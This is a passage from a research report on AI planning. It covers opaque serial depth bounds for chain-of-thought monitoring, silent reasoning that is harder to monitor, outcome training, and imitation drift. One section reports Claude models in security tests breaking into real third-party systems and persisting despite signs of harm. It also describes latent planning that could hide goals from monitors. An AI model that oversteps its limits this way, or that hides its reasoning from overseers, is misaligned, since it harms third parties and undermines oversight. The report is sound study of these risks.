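The goals in these experiments are also modest. Each is a word or sound in the model's own text, usually within a line. Reaching it takes grammar and vocabulary, but the model doesn't have to predict how a reader will react or what will happen in the world, and none of the experiments shows a model comparing such outcomes. The mechanisms also seem to be specific to their tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for articles and for couplets, and Maar and colleagues found different ones for rhymes and for answers to questions. A model that plans a rhyme therefore doesn't necessarily contain a general planner that could pursue other goals.

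Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but the planning they did see increased with model size. They still think latent planning deserves monitoring, because a model that could plan at length without writing anything down might pursue a hidden goal that people reading its written reasoning wouldn't notice.

They also suggest that ordinary language-model training does little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", its next prediction still follows the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. When a model trains on text it has written itself, as in much reinforcement learning, it has to continue from the wrong article, which should make planning more useful. Maar and colleagues' findings loosely fit this, since models with further training to follow instructions generally showed more planning than their base versions.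 But such training changes many things at once, and neither study isolated the effect of learning from results.

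## How much planning fits in one forward pass

How far a language model can plan without writing anything depends partly on its architecture. A transformer does a lot of arithmetic for each token, but most of it runs in parallel, while planning often needs steps that build on one another. To choose a third move, for example, a planner usually has to know where the first two lead. There are therefore theoretical limits on how much planning fits in one forward pass, although they are loose.

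### Many calculations at once, few in a row

In a forward pass, information goes through each layer once, from first to last. The model can also read activations it computed for earlier tokens, which is how a rhyme word that Haiku chose at a line break could shape the rest of the line. But *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that these activations stay at the depth where the model produced them. Only layers 21 and above can read what layer 20 computed for an earlier token. A half-finished plan can therefore carry forward to later tokens, but it can't return to the first layer for more work, so the number of layers limits how far the model can develop it.

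A model can send a result back to its first layer only by writing it as a token. The next pass then starts from that token and runs through all the layers again. Each token carries little information, at most log₂ V bits for a vocabulary of V tokens. That is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000, while the final layer's activations consist of thousands of numbers. Written reasoning relies on this loop. A model that writes 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 sequential passes through its layers, and people can read the token passed from each one to the next.

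### Counting the steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between points that people can interpret, such as one token and the next. The paper measures this length in elementary operations rather than layers, because it is often unclear what should count as a layer. Each operation combines two numbers or applies a function to one, and operations that can happen at the same time together count as one step. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

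Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the hidden units replace negative sums with zero.

- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to remove negatives. There is only one input, so there is nothing to add.
- The second takes 4 steps, one to multiply, two to add four products and one to remove negatives.
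- The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations in all, but no chain of them is longer than nine.

In general, many different circuits compute the same function f, and the depth of f is that of the shallowest:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here C ranges over circuits that compute f, and P ranges over the paths through each circuit. The circuits must be of reasonable size, because otherwise a huge table of answers like Shannon's dictionary could make a long calculation look shallow.

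Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in one circuit that works. This gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, it is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, or 2^17, the bound is 11,322 + 340 = 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. Gemma 3 1B, a model from the same family with a billion weights, has a bound of 4,490.

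These figures describe what the architecture allows, not what the model does. A copy of Gemma with random weights would have the same bound, although it couldn't plan anything. Each of the 11,662 steps is also a tiny operation, such as a single addition, rather than a step of reasoning. The bound is also loose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program for counting the steps automatically gives 14,856 for the same model because it misses some ways to combine operations.

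### Why long plans need depth

Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect trouble with long plans. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r for taking each action in each state, and a probability p of ending up in each possible next state. When the number of moves is fixed, a planner can find the best policy by working backwards, much as Shannon's program does:

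$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

V_t(s) is the largest expected total reward the planner can get from time t onwards, starting in state s. A computer can calculate V_t for every state at once, but only after it has calculated the values for time t + 1.

In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a Markov decision process is P-complete. This means that the problem is in P, the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It also means that a program can translate every other problem in P into this one with very little serial work.

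A circuit is shallow here if its size is reasonable and its depth grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. If shallow circuits could solve all such planning problems, they could solve every problem in P by first translating it into a planning problem. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in P are inherently serial. If they are right, no family of shallow circuits can find optimal plans in general. A forward pass is shallow in this sense because its depth hardly grows with the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass.

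The theorem concerns exact answers to the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, and it has little to do with short plans. Take a problem with 1,000 states and four actions. By the counting rules above, each stage of the backward calculation takes 14 steps: one to multiply, ten to add a thousand products, one to add the reward and two to find the best of four actions. A circuit 11,662 steps deep could therefore work through 833 stages. A real transformer would manage far fewer, because it spends most of its depth adding up long lists of numbers. Training would also have to find weights that perform this calculation. But a 60-layer model that completed one stage per layer could still look 60 moves ahead in a problem this small.

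The theorem also allows for good approximations, which are usually all that a player needs. And some problems have shortcuts. A piece that moves one square at a time around a ring of ten squares is back where it started after 1,000 moves, and a network that has learned this doesn't have to follow the moves. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis themselves showed that planning becomes much easier to do in parallel when every action has a certain result, provided that someone can list all the states. (For a large Sokoban level, nobody can.)

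Amortized planning also makes familiar problems easier, but it has limits. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that when the planner sees only part of the state, an efficient optimal policy most likely doesn't exist in general, even after unlimited preparation. Amortized planning therefore probably can't always replace planning at run time when the policy must be optimal. The theorem doesn't rule out efficient policies that are very good but not optimal.

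### Designs that lengthen the chain

The bound depends heavily on the design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how it grows, up to a constant factor, for a network with L layers and D activations per token, a text of T tokens, and K steps of reasoning that nobody can read:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
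| Continuous latent reasoning | K L (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory made of activations | No limit in these terms |

A recurrent network passes its internal state from one token to the next, much as the Sokoban agent carries its memory from move to move. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds the final layer's activations directly back into the first layer instead of writing a token. A model with Gemma 3 27B's depth that took 1,000 such steps before answering would have a bound of about 11.7 million.

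The full-bandwidth transformer that Wang and colleagues propose keeps the written token and sends the activations back as well. The next pass starts from

$$(W^{H} h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^{G} e_t)$$

where h is the list of activations from the end of the last pass, e represents the token the model has just written, and the two W's are matrices learned in training. The function σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the token acts as a filter on the activations. Models of this kind with a billion parameters did about as well as standard models that had trained on 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning. The total amount of serial computation stays the same, since writing T tokens takes T passes either way. But a long chain of it can now run through activations without depending on the text.

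Looped transformers are a milder case. They run the same layers several times before producing each token, so running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as a single pass through 120.

For text diffusion models, the bound depends on whether people can read the model's intermediate states. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, starts from a canvas of random tokens and repeatedly revises them all together. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a mixture of the representations of likely tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts its depth at 608,016 if these mixtures are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the depth of the Gemma 4 model it is based on (21,235). If people can read the mixtures, its depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The 608,016 figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually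 stops after 12 to 16, so its normal depth would be about a third as large.

To find out which number is more realistic, the researchers kept only the eight most probable tokens in the mixture at each position and gave all the others the same low score. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% also worked. The likely tokens were mostly guesses at the final text in the same place or nearby. These findings are good evidence for the lower number, at least for this model. Engels and colleagues warn that a lot of training on results could make the intermediate states of later models much harder to read.

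Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a different rule to decide which intermediate states are readable. A state counts only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material people understand, and no later design change has added new symbols or given the old ones a different kind of meaning. DiffusionGemma therefore has a high depth on their measure, whatever experiments reveal about its mixtures. They doubt that such experiments will work as well on larger models. A practical advantage of the rule is that developers can apply it before training starts. Its weakness is that written reasoning still counts as readable even if further training has turned it into gibberish.

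For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, their measure is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920 steps. Doubling the width adds 240 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations differently, so their figures are not comparable with these. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps, and depth has grown slowly in recent years even though the models have become far more capable.

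OpenAI may have begun to change this with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* described its design as using "recurrent depth", and Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* says this lets the model compute for longer before each token of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. That increase is still far smaller than continuous latent reasoning would allow.

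### What models solve without writing

Researchers can also measure silent reasoning directly by making a model answer immediately. Not long ago, models did poorly on such tests. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models that often failed to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" unless they first wrote that the performer is John Lennon.

Ryan Greenblatt later measured the same ability with mathematics problems in Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning). Greenblatt rated each problem by how long a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school competition, would need to solve it, then estimated the difficulty at which a model gets half the problems right. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, estimated the solving times, though Greenblatt would have preferred to time real people.

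*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier models managed problems that would take about six. An OpenAI study of the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which the Russian business magazine Инк summarizes, also found that newer models can more often solve hard tasks without writing out the steps.

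Astra has also improved at chaining facts. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that require several facts in a row. Sol did badly on all the hand-picked examples, while Astra did well on some and failed others.

A student spends much of the 40 minutes on false starts, writing and checking, so the figure should not be read as a length of silent thought. A model that recognizes the right method may need only a short chain of steps. Competition problems also resemble one another, which favours learned shortcuts. Solving one is also a different task from comparing the outcomes of actions. The increase from six minutes to 40 could come from greater depth, better heuristics, or both.

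A model can fit more planning into one forward pass without greater depth. Sheffield and colleagues mention a training method that teaches a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in a single pass. This method applies amortized planning to the model's own reasoning and leaves the depth bound unchanged.

To distinguish step-by-step computation from shortcuts, researchers could test a trained model on chains of lookups in made-up tables, where each result determines which entry to read next and there is no pattern to learn. Lengthening the chain one link at a time until the model fails would measure how many dependent steps it can take in one pass, which may be far fewer than its architecture permits.

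## Language models trained on task success

Developers can also get better answers from a network of fixed depth by running it many times and choosing among the results. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers to a question, scores each one and returns the best. This is explicit search, with whole answers in place of chess moves. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the scorer never makes a mistake, the program succeeds with probability

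$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A model that solves a problem on 20% of its tries will solve it at least once in eight tries 83% of the time, since 1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 0.83, but eight tries take eight times as much computation as one. Training on task success can move the selection of successful tries from run time into the weights.

### Training on the winners

The most direct method is to run best-of-N on a large set of training questions, keep the winning answers and train the model further on those. If x_i is a question and y_i its winning answer, the new policy is

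$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A model that learned this perfectly would succeed 83% of the time on its first try. Real training falls short of that, and the improvement also has to carry over to new questions. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) still supports this target, because it shows that among policies equally close to the original model, the best-of-N policy is nearly the best at producing answers that beat the original's. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to bring its distribution of answers closer to the one best-of-N would produce. On several benchmarks, this worked better for Google's Gemma models than rival training methods.

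Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of process sharpening, and in their version the model is its own scorer. For each prompt x, the trained policy should give the answer y that the base model (the model as it was before this training) scores highest:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\ r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The score r_self can be any measure of the base model's confidence. In the main results, it is the logarithm of the probability that the base model assigns to the whole answer.

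A model can improve this way without new information because computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. A model that picks the likeliest token at each step may miss it. The researchers trained Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most probable of 50 answers to each question. Compared with picking the likeliest token at each step, this raised accuracy in relative terms by 19% on a set of hard mathematics problems, 12% on logic questions and 2% on grade-school arithmetic.

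Developers can also reward good answers directly, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The ideal result is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(y \mid x)/\beta}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 1/3. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^3, or about 20. A model that started with a 20% success rate, or odds of 1 to 4, ends with odds of 20 to 4, or a success rate of about 83%. One answer from the trained model is therefore correct about as often as the best of eight answers from the original model.

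The formula also implies that an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Huang and colleagues prove that training by sampling needs more tries when the best answer is less probable, so an answer that appears once in 1,000 tries takes something like 1,000 tries to find. Methods that explore deliberately can sometimes need fewer tries.

After training, developers can delete the sampling loop and the scorer. Statement (a), that no search program runs around the network, was false of the original system but becomes true once they do this, although the answers may be much the same.

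### A search written out in text

Training can compress the many tries of best-of-N sampling into one, and Huang and colleagues think this is because the tries don't depend on one another. They contrast this with step-by-step reasoning, which a network generally can't compress into a single pass. A model trained on task success can still do such reasoning by writing it out.

The best-known demonstration is R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it from an ordinary base model without any examples of worked reasoning, and used a template to instruct it to reason before answering. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the right format, not on the quality of the reasoning.

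For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared each reward r_i with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 get the same format reward, each correct answer has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

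During training, R1-Zero's first-try success on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly checked its work, revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches. In one example, it writes "Wait, wait" partway through an equation and starts the derivation again.

Outcome training may have reinforced behaviours the models already had, such as checking and backtracking. Base models learn from text in which people check and correct themselves, and several studies have found such behaviour before any outcome training. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes evidence that models without these habits improve less under the same training.

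Reasoning of this kind is itself a run-time search. The model proposes an approach, follows it, judges the result, and then continues or tries another. The program around the network only picks tokens and adds them to the text, with no hand-written routine for generating or comparing approaches. Statement (a) is therefore true of the code, but it does not imply that the system doesn't search at run time. Here, training has stored a way of searching in the weights, and more time to write can improve the model's answers, as more time to think improved the Sokoban agent's results.

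Some of this text does not help the model solve the problem, though. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, gave an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model further outcome training, which halved its use of words like "wait" and "actually" per solution. On problems that the model finished both before and after this training, its accuracy was about the same, which suggests that much of the apparent backtracking was hesitation.

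### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether outcome training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model even when both get many tries.

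Training can raise a model's average success rate on one try while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many tries. Suppose a base model solves problem A on half its tries and problem B on 2% of them. Its average success rate on one try is 26%, but in 256 tries it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero, the average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve B.

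Yue and colleagues found that models trained on task success solved more mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems than their base models when given one try, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 tries. In a separate training run, first-try success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

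The base models could reach correct answers through valid reasoning, not only by guessing. The researchers read a base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions for the two competition problems they checked, so it could already produce those solutions.

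A model trained on written reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation therefore extended what the model could do, whereas outcome training mostly made it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

Later studies have challenged these conclusions, partly because Yue and colleagues tested fairly short training. The ProRL paper reported that much longer training on a wider range of tasks lets models solve problems their base models can't. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found no such gain from its own standard training. With 64 tries, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, and the team cancelled a planned longer run. The team had not tried ProRL's method and left open whether it would work.

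Yang tested a ProRL model and 19 other released models, and divided each one's gain in first-try accuracy into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries. After subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, the third part was at most 2.1 percentage points for any model on any of four test sets. All of the ProRL model's gain on physics at its training length limit came from finishing in time. But all 20 models were trained from models that could already reason at length, which left less to add, and eight failed tries are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

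A falling pass@256 can also hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is already virtually certain to solve it in 256 tries. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 but still narrows the model's range of answers. In their runs, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average first-try success on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

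The model began solving some problems early in training that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Unlike DeepSeek's method, theirs learns from a group of wrong answers by making those answers less probable. These results don't prove that the abilities were new, because a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

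Controlled experiments avoid some of this uncertainty because the researchers know all of the base model's training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then rewarded them for solving other problems. On problems of the original length, pass@128 never improved. When the rewarded problems were slightly harder, with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on longer problems. The gains disappeared when the model could not solve the rewarded problems even occasionally.

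Long problems also show why it is hard to separate old abilities from new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making each step more reliable can make a whole solution achievable. For instance, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete 30 steps about once in 44,000 tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds 21% of the time. No single step is new, but in practice the model can now solve a problem it couldn't before.

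It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine steps from rewards alone. In an experiment Qu describes, models learned two functions f and g separately, then learned to compute f(g(x)) through outcome training. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such gain unless the model had already seen some examples of combined problems. When it had, training extended the skill to longer chains. Qu's own tests on three small models suggest why the results differ. Models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training, but a modest number of worked examples was enough for them to begin improving.

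Results also conflict for agents, which use tools over many steps. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 base models with their released versions on three sets of agent tasks, giving the base models a simple prompt and a more forgiving tool interface. On simulated shopping tasks, the base version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters solved over 85% within 128 tries, while the released version solved 56%. The released version always succeeded on 26% of the tasks, compared with none for the base version, but always failed on 44%, compared with 12.4%. The base models scored higher on a measure of gains from extra tries in 36 of 42 comparisons. The released models had also received other kinds of training, so outcome training may not explain the whole effect. *KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for its own agents, which improved at every number of tries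 and solved some tasks they had never solved before.

By late 2026, the evidence suggested that whether outcome training adds new abilities or concentrates existing ones depends on the base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this the current consensus. Outcome training mostly concentrates existing abilities when a model already succeeds fairly often, and it can add new ones on problems just beyond the model's reach. If the model never succeeds, training that rewards only success has nothing to reinforce. The distinction matters less for safety than it may seem, because a strategy that a base model uses once in 1,000 tries can become its usual behaviour if training rewards the results. Users will then see the system behave very differently, even though the ability isn't new.

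### Test tasks that reached real systems

Incidents during security tests in 2026 showed how persistently current models can pursue a task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases involving Anthropic's Claude models, whose training includes reinforcement learning. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a practice machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into real systems belonging to others.

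Anthropic judged two patterns misaligned: biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. In some cases, though, a model tried to stop. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

The company also edited the evidence shown to the models and reran them from points in the original transcripts. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved almost the same, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. A third model had stopped in the original incident when it recognized that its surroundings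 were real, but it continued in most reruns.

These reruns are behavioural tests of statement (c), that a system does not steer toward outcomes. The models did steer toward outcomes, though how much varied with the model and with what it had been told. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

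The incidents reveal much less about what happened inside the networks. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation, because they had written this in their reasoning. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about beliefs on that basis. Its study of Mythos 5's activations found only weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state, and such a difference would not show how the model chose its actions. The same persistence could come from comparing outcomes within the layers, from planning in the written reasoning, or from a learned habit of trying something else whenever a step fails. Anthropic also did not find a single cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as they went on.

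## A transformer trained to imitate an optimizer

When a chess network plays a bad move, it is hard to tell whether it chose the wrong aim or failed to carry out the right one. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied imitation in a much simpler setting, where a network copies a short program that moves step by step toward a known minimum. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving too erratically to pursue any goal. A small version of this question is whether a network trained to copy an optimizer learns the optimizer's target sooner than it learns to reach that target reliably.

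### An optimizer's steps as text

The program minimizes a function of four variables:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A\,(x-b)$$

The function is lowest at the point b, and the matrix A sets how steeply it rises in each direction. A has a condition number of 50, which means that the function curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, like a long valley with steep sides. At each step, the program moves a distance of 0.005 straight downhill:

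$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.005\,\frac{A(x_t-b)}{\lVert A(x_t-b)\rVert}$$

The researchers recorded 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each from random starting points, which gave them about 80 million pairs of a position and the step that followed. They wrote the numbers as strings of digits and signs, then trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict the step from the position, one symbol at a time. To test a network, they had it predict a step, used a program to add that step to the position, and gave the network the new position as its next input. Each network made 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

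Hägele and colleagues describe this as training a mesa-optimizer, but the networks may not fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The original program calculates the downhill direction from a formula without comparing alternatives, and a network could learn to approximate that formula without searching internally. Like other policies that don't take their goal as an input, such a network would keep moving toward the old target if someone changed b.

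### Splitting the error

Let z be the point where a run ends, and let z̄ be the average of these points over many runs. The average squared distance from the target then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-b\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert \bar z-b\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-\bar z\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is how far the runs miss on average, and variance is how widely they scatter. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

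$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

It is 0 if every run misses in the same way, and 1 if the misses cancel out on average. (In the experiment, distances in steep directions count for more, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Suppose the target is 0 on a line, and a small network's two runs end at 6 and 14. Their average is 10, so the squared bias is 100, the variance is 16 and the error is 116. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 16/116, or 14%. A larger network's runs end at −2 and 4. Its squared bias is 1, its variance is 9 and its error is 10, so its error-incoherence is 90%. The larger network has lower bias and lower variance, but variance makes up a much larger share of its error.

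In this experiment too, bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. Error-incoherence also rose during each run, although in the smaller networks it levelled off when they lost the optimizer's path and stopped making progress. The networks always chose the most probable symbol, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from random sampling.

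*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, objects that the small networks' bias comes from a lack of ability and is not evidence about wrong goals. In the comments, one of the paper's authors questions the distinction between ability and propensity, on the grounds that a propensity is just a tendency to behave a certain way. But the distinction matters for risk. A network that stalls halfway down the valley has a consistent error, but it may do nothing to return to that spot if someone moves it. Falling bias might therefore mean only that larger networks get stuck less often.

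### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues also tested language models from summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They gave each model the same questions and programming tasks at least 30 times. The errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, an extreme case that the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every try.

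Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Both halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that does not depend on the models. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can justify more. The researchers did not study the mechanism, so this explanation remains possible.

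The effect of model size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On the easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest ones, consistency stayed about the same or declined slightly, and the trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

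RobertM argues that consistency improved with size or stayed the same in most of the experiments, and that the paper's abstract emphasizes the exceptions. One of the paper's authors replied that error-incoherence clearly rises in two of three settings, the synthetic optimizer and a survey. In the survey, 11 people ranked AI models, animals, people and organizations by either intelligence or coherence, so it measures opinions rather than errors. The results for language models are mixed. In their revised blog post, the researchers call the relationship inconsistent and describe the effect of longer reasoning and action as their most robust finding.

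### Why imitators drift

An imitator learns from situations that its source encountered, but when it acts, its own choices determine what it encounters next. A mistake can take it somewhere the source never went. It has no examples to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task with T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the imitator errs in a situation its source would encounter. The imitator's total cost J(π) then satisfies

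$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J(π*) is the source's cost. The length of the task counts twice because a longer task has more steps at which the imitator can go wrong, and also more steps left for a mistake to spoil. If ε is 0.001, drift can add a cost of up to 10 over 100 steps and up to 40 over 200. Some tasks really do produce this quadratic growth, so no general proof can improve on it for ordinary copying.

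Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, and an expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The researchers add these answers to the training data, train again and repeat. The learner therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If ε now stands for the error rate in the learner's own situations, the bound becomes

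$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + uT\varepsilon$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, an error rate of 0.001 adds at most 0.6 over 200 steps. But u can be as large as T when mistakes are irreversible, like pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban, and then the guarantee is no better than before. One of the tests of DAgger used a near-optimal planner as the expert in a Super Mario game, so the learner was copying a search program and getting corrections from it.

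An imitator can avoid drift even without such corrections. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes imitators trained with logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models. If the source always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network can represent its policy exactly and uses the same weights at every step, the bound on lost reward grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward also has a fixed maximum, the bound doesn't grow with T. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks.

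The conditions that keep an imitator's errors from building up are demanding. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats ordinary language-model training as a form of behavioural cloning and finds that errors can still build up when the model can't represent its source exactly, as is presumably normal for a network that copies people. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes problems in which errors grow exponentially with the length of the task, however long the demonstrations are.

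Hägele and colleagues trained their networks only on the optimizer's own paths, so the training data included no corrections for states the networks reached themselves. Errors are easier to recover from in this task than in tasks with irreversible actions, because the optimizer's next step points downhill from any point a network reaches.

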